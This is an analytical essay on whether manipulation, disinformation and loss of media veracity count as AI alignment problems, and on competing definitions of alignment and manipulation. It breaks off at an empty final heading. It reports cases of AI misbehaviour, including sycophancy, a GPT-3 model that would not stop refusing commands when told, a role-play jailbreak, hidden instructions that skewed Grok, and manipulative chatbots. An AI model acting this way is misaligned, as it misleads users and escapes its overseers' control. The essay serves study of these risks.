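# Manipulation, disinformation and loss of media veracity as categories of AI alignment risk

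## Where the three categories come from

Manipulation, disinformation and loss of media veracity are three kinds of harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do to what people know and believe. Manipulation concerns how a system steers people, disinformation concerns falsehoods spread on purpose, and media veracity concerns whether a text, picture or recording is what it appears to be. In June 2022, Yoshija Walter presented the three together in a short opinion article, *Building Human Systems of Trust in an Accelerating Digital and AI-Driven World*. In a second paper three months later, he called them all parts of the AI alignment problem.

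Alignment means making an AI system act as intended. It is hard partly because designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they train the system on something easier to measure. For example, a video site that wants satisfied viewers may train its ranking system on clicks, which are easy to count, and end up with a system that gets clicks whether or not viewers are satisfied. Researchers also disagree about whether the intentions or values that count should be those of the developer, the user or society at large.

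Conversational AI is any system, such as a chatbot, that exchanges messages with a user. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video, and today's chatbots are generative too. Developers usually give a chatbot preference training, which trains it to produce answers that people rate highly. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. The scores measure approval, and people can approve of an answer that is neither true nor useful.

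Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody makes or spreads to deceive. A flyer with the wrong polling date is misinformation, and it is also disinformation if a campaign printed that date to keep the other side's voters at home.

### Three questions for a reader

Walter, of the Kalaidos University of Applied Sciences in Zurich, attaches to each category a question that someone looking at a screen might ask. For algorithmic manipulation, the question is how they can know that they are getting the full truth and not a one-sided selection that an algorithm made for them. For deliberate disinformation campaigns, it is how they can know that the information comes from an honest source and not one trying to spread false information. For the veracity of the medium, it is how they can know that a message, report,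 picture, audio clip or video depicts real facts and that "a cunning AI program" did not fabricate it.

The introduction links the categories to alignment in one sentence. It argues that an AI's instrumental goals, the intermediate aims it pursues on the way to something else, do not automatically fit humans' final goals, "especially in the domain of informational control", and that people with unethical intentions can exploit them. This combines the worry that a system may go wrong although nobody wants it to with the worry that it may do exactly what a malicious operator asks. Many people would call the second misuse, and they dispute whether it belongs under alignment at all.

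Walter uses "manipulation" to mean selection. In his sense, a feed that showed a person only accurate news stories could still manipulate that person by leaving out all the accurate stories that support the opposite conclusion. Later authors mostly use the word for influence within a conversation, where a chatbot might flatter, pressure or mislead the user. Evidence about one kind of manipulation does not apply to the other without further argument, because a ranking system chooses among things other people wrote, while a chatbot writes the message itself and can adapt it at every turn.

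His third category is also narrower than "loss of trust in the media", which people sometimes take it to mean. It concerns whether a particular item is genuine. The audience's trust can change independently of that, since people may go on believing a fake, or stop believing a real recording because they have heard how good fakes are. Erosion of shared trust is a possible consequence of the problem. The wording also combines two tests, whether an item depicts real facts and whether a machine made it. A language model can write an accurate weather report, and a real photograph can mislead if it has a false caption.

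The three categories can overlap because each sorts items by a different feature. Manipulation concerns how an item reached the reader, disinformation concerns the motive of its source, and loss of media veracity concerns how it was made. If a political group commissions a fake video and pays a platform to show it to selected voters, the video could fall under all three.

### The difficulties and the remedies

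The article's two main cases are Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which turns a plain English description into a picture. Walter wrote that people could barely tell DALL-E 2's output from real photographs or human artwork, and that OpenAI was hesitant to share the technology with the public for ethical reasons. He goes through three common complaints about large language models, the systems that generate text: they need a great deal of computing power, they pick up prejudice from the internet, and they make plagiarism hard to detect. He focuses on a fourth problem that he considers less discussed, which is how anyone can trust the output. Trust here may mean knowing whether information is true, or knowing that a human produced it, if that is what one believes.

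He sees three difficulties behind the cases. The first concerns what he calls reality monitoring, a person's ability to check a claim against the world. In everyday physical life, people can often go and look, or ask an expert. Online, it is hard to check an assertion or to know whether an expert's comment really comes from the expert. The second is tailored information delivery, in which platforms choose what to show people based on the traces they leave behind. He writes that Cambridge Analytica did this deliberately to influence voters, whereas for YouTube or Instagram it is an accepted business model. He concedes that with so much material online there is in a sense no alternative, but people end up in separate informational worlds, often without knowing it. The third is a lack of transparency. Users have no real way to find out who created an item, how it was made, or how it reached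 them.

Tailored delivery clearly belongs with his idea of manipulation. Reality monitoring is about equally relevant to disinformation and fabricated media, and opacity makes all three worse. The three difficulties therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the three categories.

His social remedies begin with institutions. He argues that search engines, news portals and chatbot providers should correct false information as soon as they spot it, tell users about the mistake, and lose their reputation if they don't. Several competing bodies should curate information, as agencies do when they rate investments, so that each can criticize the others and none has a monopoly. Those who curate data should disclose how information was produced and who can vouch for it, and AI systems should report where they learned something and where a user can check it. He also wants AI systems to offer a range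 of perspectives, not just the statistically most likely answer. He mentions PALMS, a "process for adapting language models to society", as an early attempt to give a model particular values.

The digital remedies are online cultures and spaces of trust, and brands and certificates for reliable information. The certificates would work like the fair trade label Max Havelaar, whose customers trust the stamp instead of investigating the plantation. Blockchains might store them. Walter asks who would be entitled to issue the certificates, who would decide which ones are good, and what would happen if a trusted brand abused its position. He suggests that reputation and market dynamics might govern them, and also calls for teaching critical thinking on a large scale.

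That answer is weaker than it looks, because careless certifiers lose business only if customers find out about the carelessness, and reality monitoring is difficult because customers mostly can't. Little of the programme concerns building AI systems. Source disclosure, multiple perspectives and PALMS would change the models, but nearly everything else would leave them as they are and put trustworthy organizations around them. That is a sensible goal, but not one alignment researchers usually work on.

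Walter's article is a conceptual proposal, and its factual support comes from the two cases. It contains no data from experiments, user surveys or incident counts, and Walter did not try to show that three is the right number of categories.

### Cambridge Analytica and the official record

In Walter's account, the company, founded in 2014, offered personality tests on Facebook and collected data from the participants and their friends. It gathered around 50 million data sets for about a million dollars. These became the basis for manipulating the US elections, "among others", by automatically targeting voters through their fears and weaknesses. He cites a 2019 memoir by Brittany Kaiser, a former employee, as his source for the manipulation.

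The part about data collection holds up well. Commissioner Noah Phillips laid out the steps in *Opinion of the Commission*, the decision in the case against the company by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that they could predict a person's scores on a standard personality scale from the public pages the person "likes" on Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, owned a Facebook app that still ran under old platform rules, which let an app read the profiles of its users' friends. In the summer of 2014, a survey firm recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars and let the app read their profiles. Kogan trained an algorithm on their answers and likes until it could estimate personality from likes alone. He could then score their friends, who had never seen the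 survey. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score. Finally, he and the company matched the scores to US voter records, without which the project would have had little value to its client.

The app collected data from some 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Half the participants had at first refused access to their profiles, so Cambridge Analytica and Kogan added a promise that the app would not download names "or any other identifiable information". But it did collect users' Facebook IDs, which lead directly to named profiles. This was the main deception that the FTC established (the others concerned the company's claims about a transatlantic privacy scheme). The false promise misled survey takers about their data, before any voter saw an advertisement. Phillips also took the facts as the complaint alleged them, because the company was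 bankrupt and never answered. The FTC (2019) reported that the company had to delete the data and all work derived from it.

Some of Walter's details need correcting. The company dates from December 2013. The FTC put the cost of running the app and analysing its data at a little over $500,000, about half his figure, though he may have had other spending in mind. He also writes that the company was said to have been involved with 44 US presidential candidates in 2014, but there was no presidential election that year. The number matches chief executive Alexander Nix's claim about 44 American political races of all kinds.

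The larger claim, about manipulating elections, has less support. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents from the company and its associates. The ICO (2020) reported to Parliament that the company mostly used well-known methods built on free, widely used software libraries. The company seems to have exaggerated when it advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people in their training data, but their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that staff doubted the reliability of the work and worried about what their leaders were telling the public.

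The ICO found that Kogan's data eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters. The company combined them with commercial and voter records, scored people on partisanship and similar traits, and identified groups that a campaign could target with advertising. The ICO suspected that some of this was used in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, or which data. His data could not have played a part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because they described American voters. The company had analysed some UK Independence Party membership data, but the ICO found no involvement in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries.

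Those findings also have limits. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures declined to be interviewed. More importantly, neither regulator tried to measure whether the advertising changed anybody's vote. The record supports deceptive data collection and a serious intention to profile and target voters, but it leaves open whether the targeting worked. Walter's statement that the data were the basis for manipulating elections therefore goes further than the official evidence.

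Even as he describes it, the case is an awkward example of algorithmic manipulation. The algorithms estimated traits and sorted people into groups, and humans with clear aims decided what to do with the groups. If the system had worked perfectly, it would have done exactly what its operators intended. A recommendation feed that narrows what people see because it was built to hold their attention would have been a better example of a system's goals differing from its users' goals, but he mentions such feeds only in passing.

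### The "locked-in" paper

The second paper, Walter's *A Case Report on the "A.I. Locked-In Problem"* (2022), is mostly about conversations with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model then among the best known, rather than the three categories. Walter told it to call itself Paula, then to delete the conversation and start afresh, but it kept calling itself Paula. In another session, after some talk about pop singers, it refused to change its name at all. When he asked it to refuse his next three commands, the results differed almost every time. Sometimes it stopped after three, sometimes it never began refusing, and sometimes it refused everything, including the request to stop, until he restarted it.

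He calls this the locked-in problem. A model enters a storyline and cannot reliably leave it, because no part of the model oversees the conversation and keeps control. He counts this among the most serious problems in alignment. It is an alignment problem, since a model that won't stop when told to is not acting as intended. But his evidence is a few printed conversations with one model, chosen from many, with no count of how often each outcome occurred, which makes the ranking harder to accept. He also reports that restarting the program ended the loop, and his fear is about later systems with wider uses than chat.

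None of these conversations tests the three categories. GPT-3 was not selecting news for anyone, nobody was using it to deceive, and no recording's authenticity was in question. The closest example is unintentional misinformation. After correctly describing Justin Bieber as a Canadian singer, GPT-3 went on to describe Selena Gomez, Taylor Swift and Lady Gaga as Canadian too.

Walter brings up the three categories in a single passage near the end, where he recalls algorithmic manipulation, deliberate disinformation campaigns and "the lack of clarity in the veracity of the medium", and states that all of them belong to the alignment problem. He defines that problem much as he did in June, as a mismatch between an AI's instrumental goals and the final goals that people set for it. His example is a machine that is told to eradicate cancer and does so by eradicating humans. He does not explain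 how this definition covers a disinformation campaign, in which the machine may do exactly what its user wants.

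## Whether these harms are alignment problems

Walter gave no argument for counting the three problems as alignment problems, but one is easy enough to supply:

1. An aligned AI system does what the right party wants.
2. The right party does not want the system to manipulate or deceive people.
3. So a system that manipulates or deceives people is misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim that an aligned system does what the right party wants is close to a definition, though some researchers prefer "tries to do", which leaves room for honest failure. The claim about what that party wants is the problem, because the right party could be the user, the developer or the public. A propagandist who asks a chatbot for a fake news story does want people to believe something false. A chatbot that writes the story is aligned if the propagandist's wishes are the ones that count,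 but misaligned if the public's are.

Walter refers to "our terminal goals that we set for the program" without saying whether "we" means whoever typed the instruction or humanity in general. His cancer example is an alignment failure on either reading, since nobody wanted that result, but whether a disinformation campaign is one depends on who "we" are.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists several things the word "want" could refer to, including a person's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if they were well informed, and their interests. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief may be delighted with the conversation and come back for more. This counts as a success by the standard of revealed preferences, and as a failure only if alignment means serving people's informed preferences or their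 interests.

### Narrow and broad senses of alignment

Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind study unintended harms that result directly from a mistake by a system's designers. They call the mistake misspecification, meaning a gap between what the designers had in mind and what they built. It can arise from the training data, the training process, or a failure to consider situations unlike those in training. Misspecification can lead to manipulative and deceptive language, so part of Walter's list falls within their subject. But they expressly set aside malicious use, which they say can produce disinformation, as well as users who misunderstand a system's output and people who trust it too much. They describe these as important issues that their own work complements, so they are leaving disinformation to other research rather than judging it less important.

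*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) defines a system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. Dung accepts that a system aligned with malicious designers might be extremely harmful, and he treats making AI good for the world as a separate, larger task, which he calls "the problem of beneficial AI". He admits that his definition is a stipulation. It gives researchers a technical question they can work on without first settling whose values are best.

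*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) takes the broad view, treating alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On this view, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for example the user at society's expense or the developer at the user's. It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. An assistant should therefore be "loyal but not too loyal" to its user. A system that unduly restricts its user for the sake of some collective goal is misaligned too.

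Somebody has to decide what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues say the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation, which they compare to democracy. They concede that practice falls well short of this. Developers often choose the principles in private, and the people who rate a model's answers may shape how it treats people quite unlike them.

### The same false report from four causes

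A chatbot might state that a bank failed this morning when the bank is sound. Depositors who believe it will withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals can bring down a sound bank. The same false statement can have different causes, and whether it counts as an alignment problem depends on the cause.

The model may have confused the bank with another of a similar name. Gabriel and colleagues would count this as misalignment, since it harms the user and benefits nobody. On Dung's definition, it depends on why the model went wrong. A chess program that tries to win but plays badly is incapable rather than misaligned, and a model without access to today's news may likewise be unable to answer correctly. Still, Dung argues that many chatbot falsehoods are alignment failures. One of his reasons is that GPT-3 did better at reasoning and mathematics when prompted to think step by step, which shows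 that it already had the ability. This is more convincing for arithmetic than for questions about bank failures, because thinking step by step cannot supply this morning's news. But a model without that news could still express uncertainty. If the developer wanted it to do so and it was capable of it, the confident answer is misalignment in Dung's sense too. Kenton and colleagues would also include errors learned from false statements in the training text, since they regard such text as a fault in the specification. The developer is best placed to fix these problems, by improving the data, connecting the model to current news or training it to express doubt.

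The answer could also come from sycophancy. Suppose the user wrote that they had never trusted the bank and were sure it had gone under, and the model agreed because its preference training had rewarded answers that people liked. This is misalignment on both views, and the narrow view fits this sort of case best, because the developer wanted honest answers but trained the model for approval. Dung considers the objection that such a model is aligned because it does what the raters reward and the developer set up the ratings. He replies that ratings are only a means, and that the developer ultimately wants text that is helpful, honest and harmless.

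That reply assumes that the developer does want this. If a company notices that flattery keeps customers and decides to leave it in, then on the narrow view the model has become better aligned without changing, because the company's wishes have moved closer to what the model does. Dung discusses a similar problem with social media feeds, which may show users ever more one-sided material because it makes the users easier to predict. He notes that this is a questionable example of misalignment if the designers' intentions were bad to begin with. Walter had such feeds in mind when he wrote of algorithmic manipulation, so on the narrow view, whether his first category counts as misalignment depends on the motives of technology companies. Gabriel and colleagues can judge the feed without knowing those motives, because it harms its users either way. The remedy is again mostly up to the developer.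 Kenton and colleagues suggest that somebody outside the conversation could judge the answers, since the model may have won over the person inside it.

Suppose that a propagandist who wants to start a run on the bank orders the report, and the model writes it. Gabriel and colleagues would count this as misalignment because it favours the user at society's expense. Kenton and colleagues would count it as malicious use, which is outside their subject. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, define narrow alignment as trying to do what "designers/users" want, but designers and users can want different things. Here the model has done what its user wants. If the developer trained it to refuse such requests, it has not done what its designers want, and on Dung's earlier definition it is misaligned. If the propagandist built the model, it is aligned on any narrow definition.

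Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that people can misuse a system reliably only if it follows their instructions. A model that kept straying from the subject would be of little use for propaganda. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument concerns hypothetical future systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task, and they say only that the same tradeoff might exist today in a milder form. In the bank example, the developer can train the model to refuse, but that helps less if the propagandist has downloaded a model and can retrain it. Limiting the harm then depends on the platforms that carry the report, the police, and the bank itself, which can publish a denial.

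Finally, the developer may cause the harm deliberately. Suppose the company's owner stands to profit if the bank collapses and has staff add a hidden instruction telling the model to report that the bank has failed. The model is aligned on Dung's definition, and the harm belongs to the problem of beneficial AI. Kenton and colleagues would find no misspecification, because the designers built what they intended. Gabriel and colleagues would call it misalignment, because the system serves the developer at everyone else's expense. The developer could easily fix the problem but doesn't want to, so regulators, auditors, journalists or the company's own staff would have to discover and stop it.

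Real cases may not have a single cause. In *Misalignment and misuse*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) sorts disasters by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved (misuse), the AI but not its creators (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). She then argues that these categories are less helpful for specific scenarios. In her closing example, a businessman named Bob gets a great business, a misaligned AI gets the future, and everyone else loses, which takes both Bob and the AI to bring about. The bank report could work the same way on a small scale. A propagandist might put leading questions to a chatbot that tends to agree with people, then publish a screenshot of the reply. The harm would depend on both the propagandist's plan and the model's agreeableness.

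### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

In the machine learning conference paper *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that developers steering their own models is already a practical problem. Methods for making a model follow "human intentions and values" work equally well for anyone's values. A technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They write that alignment researchers are therefore unintentionally improving the tools of censors and manipulators.

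Someone in control of a model can intervene at several points. The most thorough method is to filter the text before training, since a model cannot repeat information missing from its training data unless somebody supplies it later. But this means training from scratch, which few can afford. Adjusting the model after training, through preference ratings or written guidelines, costs less and lasts, although others can sometimes undo it or find a way around it. The easiest method is to control the running system with a hidden instruction or a filter that blocks certain answers. This doesn't change what the model has learned, but the operator can do it in moments and reverse it just as fast, so an owner who wanted to use the model to gain control of a bank would probably start there.

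Much of their evidence comes from China. Rules that took effect in 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values", and the chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The internet regulator reportedly requires each developer to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline to answer. About half of this second set concerns political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers doing ordinary safety training also collect requests that a model should refuse.

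Their main example of an owner steering a model is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon shifted. Ball and Hackemann write that someone purposely realigned Grok to promote Musk's political agenda, including claims of a white genocide in South Africa. They rely on press reports and say only that the shifts "apparently" came from changes to the hidden instructions, so the evidence for the change in behaviour is better than the evidence for the motive. Some of the changes also misfired, and Grok praised Hitler after an instruction to be more "politically incorrect". If nobody at xAI wanted that, it was misalignment even in the narrow sense, although it happened during an attempt to make the model more obedient to its owner.

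They found that Western models also censor their answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the state has already censored the Chinese text available for training. This finding is hard to place in either group. The developers did not intend the censorship, so on the narrow view it is an ordinary fault in the training data, but the data have that fault because a government decided what people could publish.

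Every alignment method suppresses or changes some output, so Ball and Hackemann need to explain when doing so is misuse. They count it as misuse when it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see the decision or challenge it. The case of the owner who profits from the bank's collapse clearly meets the second criterion. A government that orders chatbots to deny a real bank failure, to stop panic from spreading to other banks, is a harder case because it would claim to be protecting society. Gabriel and colleagues could object that the order unduly limits users, who have a strong interest in knowing where their savings are, but their account does not settle how to weigh that interest against the risk of a wider panic.

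Ball and Hackemann discuss an obvious objection, that governments have other means of censorship. They can ban a model altogether, and Western chatbots are not available in China. Some of the paper's examples support the objection. In one, a Chinese chatbot produced an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal, probably because of an output filter. Keyword blocking of this kind is much older than chatbots and draws little on alignment research. So the paper shows that people who control models use alignment methods for censorship, but not how much less censorship there would be if those methods were worse. Ball and Hackemann do not want the research to stop, because models without safeguards also hurt people. They ask for outside audits, for tests of political bias and suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation, and for enough competing models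 that users can switch.

### Whether the broad view includes too much

If a system is misaligned whenever it benefits one party at society's expense, it is hard to see which harms from AI would not count. Gabriel and colleagues include economic and environmental harms in their account of what systems owe society. If "misalignment" covers both the electricity use of data centres and a chatbot's lies about a bank, researchers can no longer use the term to decide what to work on. The term may also lead people to think that better training could solve a problem that needs a law. The word "disproportionately" is meant to limit the definition, but Gabriel and colleagues themselves ask how to apply it.

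Those who prefer the broad view can reply that a chatbot refuses a propagandist's request because its developer trained it to, often with the same preference training that taught it to be polite and helpful. It would be odd to call that training alignment when it produces a clear answer to a question about mortgages but not when it produces a refusal.

This is a good reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't require the broad view. By early 2023, people had found that they could get ChatGPT to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail by asking it to play a part. Dung counts this as misalignment because OpenAI did not want the model to do it, not because of any claim society has. A good deal of deliberate disinformation is therefore an alignment problem even in the narrow sense, provided that the developer has forbidden it. The reply doesn't cover the owner's hidden instruction about the bank,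 because whoever controls the training also controls what the model refuses. It also doesn't make electricity use an alignment problem.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. The narrow sense is more useful for investigating why a model misbehaved, because it separates a fault in the model from a bad decision by its owner. But "aligned" sounds like praise, and a company can truthfully call its model aligned in this sense even if the model serves only the company.

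### Whether a model can have the property of eroding trust

The argument at the start of this section, about systems that manipulate or deceive, applies less well to loss of trust in media, because no single output causes it. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that some harms come from the number of AI systems in use and would persist even if every system were aligned. It calls one of these harms an epistemic flood. AI makes plausible text, pictures and video easy to produce, but checking them is still slow. Even fakes that are quickly exposed take up the time of the people who expose them. When material arrives faster than journalists and officials can deal with it, people lose trust and a shared sense of what happened, even if the truth is available to anyone with time to find it.

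They argue that good enough alignment would not prevent this, because alignment makes a system conform to its operator's objectives and guarantees nothing about the combined effect of many systems. They are right about alignment in this narrow sense, but it is less clear that the systems in their examples would count as aligned in the broad sense. In one example, a citizen uses AI to write thousands of comments on a proposed regulation and overwhelms the agency that has to read them. No single comment is objectionable, but Gabriel and colleagues could say that a model which helps one person drown out everyone else favours its user at society's expense. A developer could train the model to stop after the first few dozen comments, though that would not help if thousands of people each asked for one.

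Smog is a condition of a city's air, but engineers can measure and reduce each car's emissions. Similarly, trust is a property of a population, but developers can work on how often a model makes false statements and how readily it produces fake news footage. Part of the problem is therefore a matter of alignment, at least for developers who want to reduce these behaviors.

Alignment cannot address part of the harm. Suppose a director makes a film with a video generator and says so in the opening titles. The audience sees how real it looks, and some of them start to doubt genuine footage on the evening news. The generator did what the director, its developer and probably the audience wanted, and it deceived nobody. Calling it misaligned would imply that it should have made less realistic video. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would rather test institutions than models, for example by measuring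 how a public comment system copes as the volume of AI-written submissions grows. They add that researchers still lack population-level studies of how widespread use of language models changes what groups of people believe.

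## What counts as manipulation

Developers who treat manipulation as a form of misalignment need a way to tell it from other kinds of influence, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) begins with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has already tried giving her reasons. Now he might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, or threaten to end their friendship. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

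### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that sold drinks to people who never noticed it, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reason so completely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential weaker version, in which manipulation is influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This version can't explain why nagging seems manipulative, since a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone isn't hiding anything. Widening the account to cover all non-rational influence would make it include dressing up for a job interview. A good suit is little evidence of how a person will work, yet few people would call wearing one manipulative.

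Other philosophers see manipulation as trickery. On this view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, guilt that the situation doesn't warrant, or a fixation on something unimportant. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by filling him with unfounded suspicion. Supporters disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to think it is. A campaigner who frightens voters with a false rumour that he believes manipulates them by the first standard but not by the second. The account also has trouble explaining why emotional blackmail is manipulative. If Irving warns Tonya that he will sulk for a week if she goes ahead with a plan, her belief that he will sulk may be correct, so he may not have caused any faulty mental state.

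Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Emotional blackmail is a central example. Another is a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms without being convinced. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without penalizing him for disbelief. Noggle points out, however, that most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

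Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Noggle's own theory, published in 2025, is that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. This seems strained in the case of the patient, who might sensibly decide to take a pill to keep a good relationship with the doctor. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no exact definition is possible, and that influences are manipulative to the extent that they resemble the clearest cases.

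### A definition for language agents

Kenton and colleagues combine all three accounts. They define what a language agent, a system that acts only by producing text, communicates as manipulative if it meets these conditions:

1. A person registers something from the agent.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the agent.
3. The response has at least one of three causes: something bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person is under pressure because the agent will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

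A benefit here is whatever the agent's objective rewards. For a chatbot trained on users' ratings, it could be a high rating. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation from error. If a chatbot frightens someone into changing dentists and its objective doesn't reward this, that is a mistake. Developers can't prevent every mistake, but they can change what they reward, so it helps to know which bad behaviour the reward encourages. The benefit is often easier to identify for an AI system than for a human manipulator, because developers often know their system's objective.

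The definition doesn't require intent. Kenton and colleagues argue that attributing intentions to existing AI systems is difficult and may remain so. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even human manipulators need not be aware of intending to manipulate.

They admit that the definition is broad. It covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and possibly sad stories and jokes that depend on a momentary false belief. Some entertainment might be exempt if the agent makes clear that it is entertainment. From a safety point of view, they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide what to do. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

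This breadth creates a practical problem. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that a measure that works against one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another. Disclosing an influence may help if the problem is that it was hidden, but it won't relieve pressure. The benefit condition may also exclude too much. A model trained only to predict text could learn guilt trips from novels without being rewarded when a reader feels guilty. Under this condition, its guilt trips would seem to count as errors rather than manipulation, even though the reader would feel just as bad.

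### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem about imitation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include, without settling on a single definition, and ask how to measure them.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's decisions through the user's state of mind to the reward, the incentive exists. For example, a feed rewarded for total viewing over a year has an incentive to change users' tastes, because what it shows them today affects what they will watch next month. It may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to learn that changing tastes increases viewing.

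A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and does not excuse its designers. In one test they describe, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest condition to establish, because researchers cannot directly read a language model's picture of the world.

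*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may lead them to say the system influenced them.

On one definition, a system *harms* a person if they would have been better off had it not acted. For a feed, it isn't obvious what to compare against. Without the feed, the user might have seen random posts, a rival's feed or no feed at all, and their opinions would probably have changed anyway.

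Carroll and colleagues differ from Kenton and colleagues mainly on intent and covertness. They worry that a definition without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful trick that a system found while trying random actions. But they concede that nobody agrees on how to measure intent, which makes it a poor target for a developer who wants to reduce manipulation. They also think manipulation probably has to be covert, whereas Kenton and colleagues include open pressure.

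### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, which it defines as influence that a person can at least in theory resist. The paper counts an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. The output is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer; it does this by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition requires neither intent nor any benefit to the system.

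One account distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the damage manipulation does to people's ability to make up their own minds, whatever happens afterwards. *Outcome harm* results from what people are persuaded to believe or do. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising causes process harm even if the client ends up healthier. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still have a bad outcome. For example, someone might accept a sound argument for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

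El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories could help one user and endanger another who is underweight. A developer can look for manipulative methods in a model's answers without knowing each user's circumstances.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this distinction but describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting around people's capacity to reason. It estimates process harm by counting eight cues in a model's answers, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, and outcome harm by measuring how people's beliefs and behaviour change after a conversation. In its experiments, how often the cues appeared did not consistently predict whether the model influenced people.

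Neither measure quite matches the concept of manipulation. Counting cues does not show that they were deliberate. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. A change of belief could also come from a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive" efficacy.

### Neighbouring forms of influence

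Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It can still appeal to emotions that are relevant to the decision, for example by asking a bully to imagine being bullied. It can also be tailored to the person, as when a chatbot tells a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster. But El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument full of jargon the audience can't understand is closer to manipulation, even if every step is correct.

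Nudging changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other, so choosing the more encouraging version isn't manipulative. Noggle compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still have no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival off the train before a job interview. The comparison shows that the surgeon's choice needs some justification, but it doesn't settle whether the choice is manipulative. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

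Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, so someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber may be reasoning well. Chatbots cannot use force, but threatening to end a conversation might come close to coercion if the user depended heavily on it. For most users, the threat would be ordinary pressure, which Kenton and colleagues count as manipulation.

Both Carroll and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers regard deception as manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. A guilt trip can be manipulative without causing false beliefs. True statements can also manipulate. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes.

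### Five hard cases

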